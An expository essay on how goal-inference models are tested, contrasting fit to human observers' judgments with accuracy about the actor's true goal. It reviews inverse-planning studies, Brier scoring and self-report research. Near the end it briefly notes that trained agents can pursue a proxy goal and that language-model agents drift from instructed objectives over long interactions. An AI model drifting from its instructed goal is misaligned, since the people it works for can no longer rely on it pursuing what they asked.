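# Human observers' judgments or the actor's true goal: what goal inference should be tested against

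## What does it mean to say that a goal inference is right?

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions and circumstances. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. For decades, researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have been building computer models that do it too.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, then pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be taking an erratic path to the place she was already going. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter, and be rushing off to the next thing.

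The woman is the actor, the agent whose goal is in question, and a passer-by who watches her and forms a view of that goal is an observer. Suppose a computer model is given a record of her movements and assigns most of its probability to a change of mind. A researcher could check that answer by asking a few dozen passers-by what they think she was doing, and count the model as right to the extent that it matches them. This is the observer standard, and it measures agreement. Or the researcher could find out what the woman was actually trying to do, and count the model as right if it named that goal. This is the actor standard, and it measures accuracy. Human observers can be tested for accuracy too. If every passer-by thinks she changed her mind when she had really just posted a letter, they agree completely but are all wrong.

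The actor's goal can also differ from what she achieves. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a maze whose goal is a blue gem. It spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, overlooks the two other keys it will need, and gets stuck. Under the actor standard, the right answer is still the blue gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues care about such cases because they want machines to help people whose plans go wrong, and a machine can't do that if it treats every failure as a sign that the person never wanted what they failed to get.

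Researchers test goal inferences against both human observers' judgments and the actor's true goal, and do not always say which standard they are using. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) is unusually explicit. It presents its method as a model of human intuitions about agents' goals, in contrast to an earlier method for recovering the policies of robots. For some purposes, observers' judgments are the obvious standard. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) models how people experience animations, and for a cartoon character the audience's interpretation is arguably the only thing to get right. Other projects separate the two standards. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) reports how often human raters picked the camera-wearer's goal separately from how often they agreed with one another.

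The vocabulary can be misleading, though. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) reports that the "accuracy" of a standard model got worse as tasks grew more complex, but it measured accuracy as the model's correlation with its participants' answers. In the terms used here, that is a loss of agreement, because the measure does not involve the actor's goal.

### Inverse planning

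Much of the work under either standard uses inverse planning. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, calls it the core method for inferring goals among approaches that build explicit models of other minds. Inverse planning starts with an actor's actions and infers which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to take them, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and finds actions that would reach it.

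The calculation starts from a list of possible goals. If the list contains only final destinations, the model can explain the running woman only as someone who moves erratically. To account for a change of mind, the model must allow goals to switch midway, and to account for the letter, it must allow subgoals. A longer list isn't automatically better, because a model with enough subgoals can explain any irregularity in any path.

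Each goal on the list then gets a prior probability, which is how likely it was before anyone saw the actor move. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models a human and a robot who cooperate to fetch one of four coloured gems, and gives all four the same prior. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) instead gives lower priors to goals that take more effort to achieve.

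Next comes the likelihood: for each goal, how probable would the observed actions be if the actor had that goal? An efficient step towards a goal is probable under it, a detour less so. Bayes' rule combines the two quantities:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The model multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

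A small invented case shows the arithmetic. A woman reaches a corner, and she is heading either for the station or for the pharmacy, with equal prior probability. If she turns left, the station is 3 minutes away in all; if she turns right, it is 5. For the pharmacy the figures are 4 minutes by the left turn and 3 by the right. She turns left. To get a likelihood from these numbers the model needs one more ingredient, an assumption about how reliably people take the better route. The usual choice is

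P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by way of that action)

where β sets how noisily the actor is assumed to plan. With a large β the actor nearly always takes the cheapest route, and with β at zero she picks at random. (Some authors use a temperature T instead, which is 1/β, so that a high temperature means much noise.) With β = 1, a woman bound for the station turns left with probability 0.88, and one bound for the pharmacy does so with probability 0.27. The posterior for the station is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If the next corner offers the same choice and she turns left again, the likelihoods multiply and the station rises to 0.91.

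The same left turn gives different answers under different assumptions. With β = 2, the first turn raises the probability of the station to 0.89, and with β = 0.5 only to 0.66. If β stays at 1 but we assume that three in four people at this corner want the pharmacy, the probability of the station is 0.52.

In work on the observer standard, the assumptions come from the observers' judgments. Baker and colleagues chose the values of β that best matched people's ratings. Ying and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.0625 to 16 and settled on 1, which gave the best overall correlation with their participants across the study's two conditions. A parameter chosen this way measures how much noise people expect in an actor, so a good fit to the ratings doesn't show how noisy real actors are.

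The same formula can therefore serve either standard, depending on its inputs. With the prior and the noise that observers assume, the posterior should resemble their judgments. The posterior gives the right odds on the actor's goal when the inputs are the true share of actors with each goal and a true description of how those actors plan. The two sets of inputs match only if observers have a correct picture of actors. Baker and colleagues leave that question open and, in their conclusion, call for further work on how people's intuitive models of action correspond to the mechanisms that really produce it.

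β alone may not give a true description of the actor. It covers random slips but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* acknowledges, not systematic departures from the best plan. For example, someone who always takes the long way home because she has never found the short cut departs systematically from the best route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore move the randomness from acting to planning. Their simulated actor searches only a limited way ahead, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The difference shows when an actor turns back. A model with only action noise treats this as a fairly ordinary slip, so it can still favour a goal that the actor has just walked away from.

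### Scores

When a model is tested against observers' judgments, the usual score is a correlation, usually Pearson's r. Baker and colleagues scaled each participant's ratings to sum to 1, averaged them over participants, scaled the averages again, and compared the results with the model's probabilities across all the animations. Pearson's r is 1 when the ratings, plotted against the model's probabilities, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

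Correlating with observers' average judgments is a looser requirement than matching them. A model that moves every human average halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.8 becomes 0.65 and 0.2 becomes 0.35, correlates perfectly with the observers, but its probabilities indicate much less certainty than theirs. Averaging also hides how much observers disagree. An average of 0.8 for goal A can come from ten people who are each 80% sure of A, or from eight who are certain of A and two who are certain of B.

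Under the actor standard, the simplest score is the probability that the model gave to the true goal. Many papers also report how often the model gave the true goal the highest probability. Neither measure is quite enough, because the second ignores how confident the model was and the first rewards overconfidence. For example, if the evidence shows that A is the goal in 8 cases out of 10, a model will get a higher average score by giving A a probability of 1 every time than by giving it 0.8.

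*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasters, who could otherwise score better by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. For each possible goal, the score takes the difference between the probability given to that goal and 1 if it was the true goal, or 0 if it wasn't. It then squares these differences and adds them up. A perfect answer scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong goal scores 2.

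Some authors divide the sum by the number of goals, which gives smaller scores. Ying and colleagues print the formula as a sum, but they report 0.19 for a model that assigns equal probability to each of four gems. The sum for that model is 0.75, so their reported figures are evidently averages over the four gems. The worked example below uses the sum, as Brier did.

Ying and colleagues also used a version of this score to pay participants. They applied the actor standard to participants, who earned a bonus for putting probability on the team's true goal. But they used the observer standard for the model, tuning its temperature to match the participants' judgments.

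Calibration is a property of a series of answers. A model is calibrated if the goals to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be the actor's goal about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration matters most when something will act on the answer, which is why *Humanoid Factors* (2026), on the design of humanoid robots, asks that their inferences about people be "not only accurate but well-calibrated". A robot that is 55% sure what someone wants should probably ask, but one that is 99% sure can fetch it. However, a model that ignores the actor and always gives each goal a probability equal to how common it is will be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Brier made this point about rain, saying that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 1, provided that they turn out to be right.

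### A model that agrees and a model that doesn't

Suppose observers watch an actor take a path and, on average, give goal A a probability of 0.8 and goal B a probability of 0.2. One model gives the same probabilities, while another gives 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. This actor's true goal is B.

The copying model does as well as possible by the observer standard but badly by the actor standard. Its Brier score against the actor's true goal is 0.8² + (0.2 − 1)², or 1.28, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The dissenting model scores 0.3² + (0.7 − 1)², or 0.18. These scores alone don't show that the dissenting model is good at inferring actors' goals and that the observers are not.

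But some other people who take the same path want A. The copying model scores 0.08 on those cases, and the dissenting model scores 0.98. Which model scores better on average depends on what proportion of the people who take this path want A.

| | This actor, who wants B | An actor who wants A | Average if 8 in 10 want A | Average if 3 in 10 want A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model (0.8 / 0.2) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
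| Dissenting model (0.3 / 0.7) | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

If 8 in 10 actors on that path want A, the observers were exactly right. The actor who wanted B was one of the other two, and no one who saw only the path could have known that. If only 3 in 10 want A, the observers share a mistaken belief about what people on that path want, and the model that copies their judgments makes the same mistake.

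When a share p of the actors want A and a model gives A the probability q, the model's average score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). A model can reduce only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The second term is the same for every model that sees only this path. It is above zero whenever the path doesn't settle which goal the actor has, which is why even the better model in the table scores 0.32 or 0.42 and not 0. Brier worked through the same numbers with weather. Where it rains on 3 days in 10, a forecaster who can't tell one day from another does best to say 0.3 every time, and scores 0.42. The two models in the table score the same when p = 0.55, halfway between their answers.

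*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example of a sensible inference that was wrong. A language model receives a list of candidate goals and a record of an agent rearranging lettered blocks. After one move, the model picks a goal. The paper's commentary describes this goal as the most likely one given that move, but marks the pick as wrong because the agent's true goal was different. Both judgments can be correct, since the move left several goals possible and the agent had one of the less likely ones.

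So misreading one actor is only weak evidence against a model. If 8 in 10 actors in the example want A, a test on one actor drawn at random ranks the worse model higher one time in five. If 3 in 10 want A, this happens three times in ten. With ten actors drawn independently, the risk falls to about 3% in the first population and 5% in the second. Accuracy has to be judged over a population of actors, and the choice of population matters. Commuters on a weekday morning and families on a Sunday may follow the same path past the station for different reasons, so the same model can be well calibrated for the commuters and badly calibrated for the families.

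## What does a close fit to human judgments show?

A test of accuracy needs a population of actors, and one of the founding studies of inverse planning had none. In the first experiment of their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with a wall in the middle and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The cover story was that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens, each moving towards a different goal. Each animation stopped partway, and participants picked the goal that seemed most likely at that moment, then rated how likely the other two were relative to it.

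The experimenters drew the paths themselves. For each one, they chose which goal the alien was heading for and, if the wall had a gap, whether the alien went through the gap or round the end of the wall. With four layouts of the goals and several stopping points per path, this gave them 99 animations.

They compared the ratings with four models. Three of them correspond to the three explanations of the running woman: M1 allows only a fixed goal, M2 lets the goal change after any step, and M3 allows one subgoal. The fourth, H, is a crude rule of thumb: the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. (Formally, H is M2 with the goal free to change at every step, so that earlier moves count for nothing.)

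In the second experiment, another group of 16 saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings. The correlations are cross-validated, meaning the researchers tuned a model on some animations and scored it on others.

| Model | The alien's goal | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
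| M1 | stays fixed | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| M2 | can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| M3 | can include one subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| H | is whatever the last move points to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

M1 and M3 do badly in the second experiment because each applies a single interpretation to the whole path, so its answer is the same at every point, while the participants' answers varied from point to point.

### The trials where the models disagree

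M2's correlation of 0.97 with human judgments is less impressive given that H, which uses only the last move, reached 0.96. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032) but small, because all four models give much the same answer in most of the animations. For example, any sensible rule will pick A as the goal when an alien is walking straight at it.

So the researchers also looked separately at trials where the models make different predictions. Suppose the wall rises from the bottom of the maze and has a gap in it, with A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. The alien goes round the top of the wall instead of through the gap. At the tenth step its latest moves fit A and B equally well, and H gives them nearly equal probabilities. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have saved steps by using the gap. M1, M2 and M3 all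 reproduce that preference. At the eleventh step the alien turns towards B, and people switched to B. M2 and H switch too, but M1 still gives A the higher probability and M3 shifts only weakly towards B.

M2 is the only model of the four that matches people at both steps. Trials of this kind account for all of H's large errors and most of those of M1 and M3. They also reveal the most about how people reason. People take the whole path into account, consider the route the alien could have taken but didn't, and drop a conclusion when a new move contradicts it. Most of this would not be visible from the overall correlation.

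M2 does not always fit observers' judgments best. In a third experiment, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. When the alien had kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, they expected it to do so again. M3's correlation with these predictions was 0.96, compared with 0.54 for M2 and H and −0.03 for M1. People seem to use different ideas of what a goal can be, depending on what they have seen. The fits do not show how people infer goals. They might apply a theory that agents are roughly rational, or they might imagine themselves in the alien's place and use their own planning. Baker and colleagues point out that their models are consistent with either account.

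### The aliens' side of the experiment

All of these findings are about observers, as the parameters show. Between the first experiment and the second, the best value of β for M2 fell from 2.0 to 0.5, which corresponds to noisier behavior by the aliens, and the best value for the chance of a goal change rose from 0.25 to 0.65. The second experiment took its paths from the first, so the aliens had not become more erratic or more likely to change goals. The second group of participants had different expectations of them, or were less sure of their own answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the new instructions may have been partly responsible, since participants were told that the scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

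The experimenters chose a goal when they drew each path, which gave it a label of sorts, but they never scored anyone against these labels. In the mazes with a gap, they sent aliens bound for A and aliens bound for B round the wall equally often. By these labels, an alien that has gone round the wall and reached the tenth step is as likely to be heading for B as for A. Leaving C aside, the participants put the probability of A at about two in three. By the formula in the previous section, their average Brier score would have been 0.56, which is worse than the 0.50 for an even split. H, the crude rule, is close to an even split, so it would have scored better than the participants.

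In the second experiment, the experimenters designed each alien's path around a single goal that never changed. M2 fits the participants' judgments well because, like them, it infers changes of goal that did not occur.

This does not mean that H infers goals better than people do. Paths going round and paths going through the gap were equally common only because that was convenient for the design, and real walkers heading for B would mostly use the gap. The participants also had reason to infer a change of mind from a path that looked like one. But a path someone drew to fill a cell in a design doesn't show how often actors with a given goal behave that way, and without that frequency there is no correct probability for an observer to give.

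In one analysis, the same paper compares the models with the paths instead of the participants' judgments, by calculating how probable each model makes the full set of paths in an experiment. In all three experiments, the model that explains the paths best also fits people best, which is some evidence that people were choosing sensibly among kinds of goal. The two rankings differ below first place, so a model can predict observers' judgments better than another model does while explaining the paths worse. In the second experiment, M3 explains the paths far better than H (a log probability of −860 against −1068), but its correlation with people's judgments is only 0.58, compared with 0.91 for H.

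Observers' judgments were the right standard for Baker and colleagues, who wanted to know how someone watching an agent works out its goal. A model that always gave the experimenters' label would have failed, because it would have predicted answers that people don't give. They compare this to intuitive physics, where people's picture of how objects move can be simpler than the truth. A model that reproduces people's mistakes about a moving ball is a good model of people, even if it predicts the ball's motion badly.

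Some test materials have no true goal to recover. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* tests its model on written descriptions of a game show. In one, the gold trophy is five steps east of a contestant, Alice, the silver trophy is three steps south of her, and the bronze trophy is five steps west of the silver. Alice takes a step south. Readers can make sensible judgments about which trophy she wants, but she is fictional and the story ends before she reaches one.

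That study also excluded 6 of its 46 participants because their top choice differed from the majority's in at least 5 of the 7 stories they read. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it also removes dissent from the consensus that the model has to match. If Alice had been a real contestant with a real goal, the researchers would have had to check whether any of the six were right.

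### Beliefs, desires and bodies

The same pattern holds in work with richer mental states. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, asked what people infer about an actor who can't see everything. In one example, a student leaves his office to get food and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought a Mexican truck would be behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

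Their model infers beliefs and desires together. It assumes that the student updates his beliefs based on what is in his line of sight, then takes an efficient route to the best meal he expects to find. Across 73 scenarios, with 16 observers, the model's inferences correlated at 0.91 with ratings of the student's desires and at 0.78 with ratings of his beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs when the researchers removed the possibility of false beliefs, and to 0.75 and 0.10 when they instead removed the penalty for walking.

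A rule based only on which way the student moved did poorly on desires (0.62) but nearly matched the full model on beliefs (0.77 against 0.78), so, as in 2009, the overall correlation can't separate the theories by itself. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and that its belief predictions fell into two clusters, while people's ratings were graded. The full model's correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects its success in distinguishing seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once the type is known, the model's predictions for individual scenarios add almost nothing (a partial correlation of 0.07).

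The researchers generated 78 scenarios and left out 5 because the student's behaviour did not fit the assumption that he was rational. The exclusion is defensible for a theory of how people interpret rational action. Researchers testing against real actors couldn't leave out such cases, because real people sometimes do things that make no sense given what they want.

Their second experiment comes close to a question with a checkable answer. Observers could not see where three food carts stood and had to infer their positions from the route of someone who could see them. The model's inferences correlated at 0.91 with the judgments of 176 people. But the researchers had produced the routes by listing the possible sequences of visits, and they again tested whether the model placed the carts where people did.

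*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) used an actor with a body instead of a dot. Participants saw a photograph of coloured blocks, with a real person's hand on one or two of them, and judged which of two finished arrangements the person was building. In other trials they saw the start and the finish and judged which move came first. The model simulates hands with a limited reach and blocks that fall when they lose support, so it can predict, for example, that pulling away a lower block will drop the upper ones into place. Its judgments correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 60 people. The correlation was 0.93 for judgments of whether the builder had used one hand or two, and 0.91 for judgments of how hard it would be for a figure to cross a row of platforms. In each experiment the model matched people's judgments better than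 simple heuristics, a version of itself without the physics, and the vision-language model ChatGPT 5.

The model also predicted how long people took to answer in the first two experiments. The more clearly it favoured one option, the faster people answered (correlations of −0.54 and −0.59). This is better evidence than ratings alone that the model works as people do, because a model that reached the same answers by a very different process would not necessarily predict their response times.

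"What was the goal?" sounds like a question of fact about the person whose hand was in the photographs, but the score measured agreement with what most participants preferred. Similarly, a good fit with the platform judgments shows that the model has captured how difficult a crossing looks. Testing whether it also captures the actual difficulty would require people to make the crossings. Shah and colleagues say that their model could in principle explain how people would build the structures themselves, so that comparison remains for later work.

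### From fitting observers to reading minds

Some papers go beyond reporting a close fit. Shah and colleagues conclude that machines meant to work smoothly alongside people should adopt models like theirs. The introduction to the 2009 paper says it will explain how people infer goals "so successfully", though none of its three experiments measures that success. The reasoning behind such remarks is presumably that the model's answers match people's answers and people are good at reading goals, so the model must be good at it too.

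The experiments support only the first step. The second step is a claim about people and the actors they watch, and it has to hold for the kind of actor and situation the model is meant for.

How much depends on it can be worked out. Suppose that, over some set of cases, a model correlates with observers at r, and observers' ratings correlate with the actors' true goals at s. The model's own correlation with the true goals must then lie within these limits:

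rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If a model's judgments correlate with people's at r = 0.97, and people's judgments correlate with the truth at s = 0.9, the model's correlation with the truth is between 0.77 and 0.98. If people are less accurate, with s = 0.5, the range is 0.27 to 0.70. If the model also fits people less closely, with r = 0.88, the range is 0.03 to 0.85, which hardly constrains the model's accuracy. A close fit to people guarantees high accuracy only when people are accurate themselves, and a moderately close fit guarantees much less than it seems to.

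Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap at the end of their 2017 paper. Moving through space to reach food is an ancient problem, they argue, and people may both plan such movements well and expect others to do the same. Their inferences about other minds could then be "not only rational but veridical". But people may make the same assumptions in situations where others plan badly, and then a model can correctly describe how people think others decide without describing how others actually decide. This might also explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking, because we expect people to be more rational than they are.

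I find no flaw in the evolutionary argument, but its scope is limited. It makes it plausible that people read goals well when they watch someone walk to lunch, but gives little reason to think they do when someone is choosing a pension. We need a different kind of evidence to know whether people actually read goals well.

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) compares observers' assumptions with real behaviour. The study used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square, and kept data from 95 of the 100 people recruited. Participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, 9 of which had no solution. Then they saw the same maps with two possible targets and judged which one another player was aiming for. The study therefore recorded both how people played when given a target and what they inferred about other players.

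On the maps where the choice of move was informative, observers' judgments agreed fairly well with players' true targets. About 88% of players made the move that the researchers had assumed would go with their target. Observers initially gave the solvable target a probability of 0.56, then raised it to 0.81 if the player moved towards it and lowered it to 0.24 if the player moved towards the other. These changes were in the right direction but slightly too small, since Bayes' rule would have given about 0.90 and 0.15 if the 88% held equally for both targets.

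Pauses are more revealing. On maps with one easy target and one hard one, players thought for an average of 2.8 seconds before the key move when they had the easy target, and 7.8 seconds when they had the hard one. Observers made only limited use of this difference. A short pause raised their confidence in the easy target from 0.69 to 0.86, but a long pause also raised it, to 0.75, perhaps because the move itself pointed towards the easy target. On another set of maps, one target could be reached by two good routes. Players took slightly longer when they had to choose between them, 6.8 seconds against 5.9. Observers made almost no use of this difference, which may have been reasonable, since it was under a second.

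When Zhang and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted observers' judgments, the best model overall did not use timing. On maps with an easy target, it did worse than its counterpart that used timing, but it did better on the rest. Tuning a model to match observers can therefore mean discarding a cue that is informative about actors.

They also tried models that took their likelihoods directly from the participants' own play, which is close to a test that Baker and colleagues had proposed in 2009. These models fitted the observers' judgments well, but a simulated planner fitted them as well or better. So, at least in this game, what people expect of a player resembles what players do but doesn't match it exactly. The comparison doesn't measure how accurate the observers were, because the researchers had constructed the moves and pauses that the observers saw. They could have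 measured accuracy by showing observers recordings of the participants' own games.

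## How can an actor's true goal be recorded?

Zhang and colleagues told each Sokoban player which square to aim for, and recorded that square as the player's goal. Giving instructions is the easiest way to label an actor's goal, but the label records only what the actor was asked to do. A player who realized that a puzzle had no solution may have stopped trying and pushed the box around until it was time to move on, and the record would still list the square as the player's goal.

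### Goals from a script

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* uses instruction on a larger scale and in settings closer to daily life. The benchmark comes from researchers at Meta who want smart glasses to work out what help the wearer would like without being asked. Its 348 participants wore glasses that record video and sound, and made 3,477 recordings (29 hours in all), each of which comes with a goal.

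The goals come from 165 scripts. In one, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin while a different kind of object sits in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether that second object is recyclable. Participants choose the object, so the label might mention styrofoam in one recording and toilet paper in another. About two-thirds of the goals are searches, and the rest include adding to a shopping list, setting a timer and sending a message. Some goals depend on the wearer's calendar, messages or habits as well as on what the glasses record. Language models wrote the calendars and messages, and the evidence of habits comes from the wearer's other recordings.

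To test people, the researchers showed them a recording and four possible goals. On the harder questions, the wrong options resemble the right one. If the goal is to search for how to train a dog to sit, the wrong options might be searches for uplifting dog videos, tree care and ways to memorise information. The easier questions use unrelated goals. Three raters, from a pool of 11 who had never seen the data, answered each of 584 questions. They picked the wearer's goal 93% of the time on the harder questions and 97% on the easier ones. The best model in the comparison, from the Qwen family, scored 84% and 91%.

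Models do much worse when they have to state the goal in their own words. Another language model graded each of these answers 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, averaged 0.55 over the full set of recordings, although it had picked the right option 88% of the time when given four to choose from. (The paper describes this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but it is an average grade.) The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But part of the drop comes from the task itself, because a model that would never have come up with recycling rules on its own can still pick them over three worse explanations.

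The two scores also use different standards. A multiple-choice answer is right only if it is the scripted goal, whereas the grader could give full marks to a different goal that also suited the situation. The researchers chose this grader because it agreed best with human raters, who had watched the video without seeing the scripted goal. When the grader and a rater compared two answers about the same recording, they agreed 76.8% of the time on which answer was better or whether the answers tied, about as often as two raters agreed (75.2%). A stricter grader, which gave credit only if the answer was closer to the scripted goal than to the other three options, agreed with raters 67.8% of the time. So the benchmark records actors' goals but grades free answers partly by what observers find plausible. That is reasonable for an assistant, since a wearer may welcome more than one suggestion, but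 it means that the score of 0.55 does not measure accuracy in the sense used here.

The scripts almost certainly made the task easier than reading people in ordinary life. Their writers planned the clues along with the goals, such as a look at an empty ingredient box. Reviewers checked each recording against its script, and about 80% were kept. The participants had originally recorded 264 hours, of which 155 passed a first quality review and 29 remained after the researchers cut the off-script parts. For the human test, they used only recordings where sight and sound were enough and where reviewers had agreed almost perfectly on the details. A person may wear such glasses at home for hours without wanting help, and the benchmark includes no such periods. However, a friend would know far more about the wearer than a few short recordings reveal, which makes ordinary life easier in that respect.

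The researchers' check of the labels is also somewhat circular. They treat people's success at guessing the scripted goals as evidence that those goals are correct. That success is good evidence that the scripts convey their goals to an observer. But a participant who follows the recycling script wants, at a minimum, to follow the script, and may not care about styrofoam. If a wearer had a goal that nobody could guess, a correct label for it would fail this check.

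A bonus for reaching the goal gives the actor a reason to care about it. Meta's participants earned $50 an hour whether or not they were curious about recycling. A Sokoban player who earned a dollar for each solved puzzle would at least lose a dollar by giving up on one. But the bonus doesn't remove the player's other goals, such as finishing early, and it can create new ones. If time is short and some puzzles are much harder than others, the player earns most by abandoning the hard ones quickly. The square recorded as the goal would then be one the player had stopped aiming for.

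### Goals built into the actor

The goal label for a simulated agent is about as certain as a label can be, because researchers write the goal into the program and the agent doesn't get bored or care about money. The agent in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze was programmed to seek the blue gem, and the characters in PHASE, a set of animations of simulated agents, also have programmed goals.

But the researchers also wrote the planner, the part of the program that turns the goal into actions. If a goal-inference model assumes the same planner, with the same amount of noise, its likelihoods are correct by construction and its posterior will be well calibrated. This is a useful check that the method works when its assumptions hold. It provides little evidence of how well the method would work on people, who don't plan with a program the researchers wrote.

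Researchers can also train an agent by rewarding it for reaching a chosen objective, and record that objective as its goal. This label describes the reward, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a gem, and the gem is in the top right corner of every training maze. An agent that heads for the gem and one that heads for the corner will earn the same reward, and researchers can tell them apart only by moving the gem. If the agent then goes to the empty corner, "the gem" was the wrong label, even though the agent reached the gem every time in training.

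Language-model agents, like people, can be given a goal by instruction, but they may not keep it. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which agents drifted from the original objective over a long interaction. The instruction is a good label for such an agent's goal during the first few steps, but a doubtful one later.

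### What actors say about themselves

None of these methods captures a goal that the actor already had, so the researcher has to ask the actor about it. An answer given before the actor starts records a plan, which the actor may abandon partway through. An answer given afterwards can include that change if the actor remembers it.

People don't always remember changing their minds. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views and moved towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A walker who switched destinations might likewise say that she had been heading to the new one from the start.

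Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. In another study, memorising word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled the chance that students would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

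Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such choices, which an observer could do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a long job application and judged the applicant, then said how much each of five details had influenced them, such as her good looks or the coffee she had spilled on the interviewer's desk. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much each detail would matter. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For judgments of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' reports were close to useless, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

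Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more about their own plans than observers do, and that a person may know which intention he was pursuing when an observer doesn't. The stocking shoppers were wrong about why one pair seemed best, but if an interviewer had asked what they were trying to do, they could truthfully have said that they were looking for the best pair. Nisbett and Wilson do not claim that people infer their own goals as an observer would. If that were so, self-report would not give us an actor standard.

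Critics dispute even the narrower claim. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the data may reflect what participants thought the situation called for, and that the similarity between actors' and observers' answers is confounded evidence. An actor who could see into her own mind and an observer with a good theory would also give similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The job-application correlations are also fragile, since each compares group averages for just five details, and averages can't show what any one reader knew about herself. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked people about the causes of a decision, when introspection is properly about the deciding itself. Someone who needs labels would do better to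 ask "what were you trying to do?" than "why?", and to ask soon, since Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes.

Which cases the actors get wrong also matters. Suppose that 100 actors each have one of two goals, and that 90 of them report theirs correctly. A model that identifies all 100 true goals scores 90% against those reports, while a model that makes the same ten mistakes as the actors scores 100%. If the actors make mistakes because they give the same plausible explanation an observer would give, a test against self-reports will reward agreement with observers while appearing to measure accuracy.

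### Goals that actors recognise

Even honest and accurate reports can leave out some of a person's goals. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had written. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had listed only 6.0 of them unaided. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the most important one.

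Lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain these omissions. In another study, Bond and colleagues recruited students who were choosing a summer internship at the time and gave them a week to think about their objectives. The 28 who finished still listed an average of only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had only recognised. They weren't simply rating everything highly, since they gave an average of just 2.9 to the chance to mentor other employees, an objective that the researchers had added as a check.

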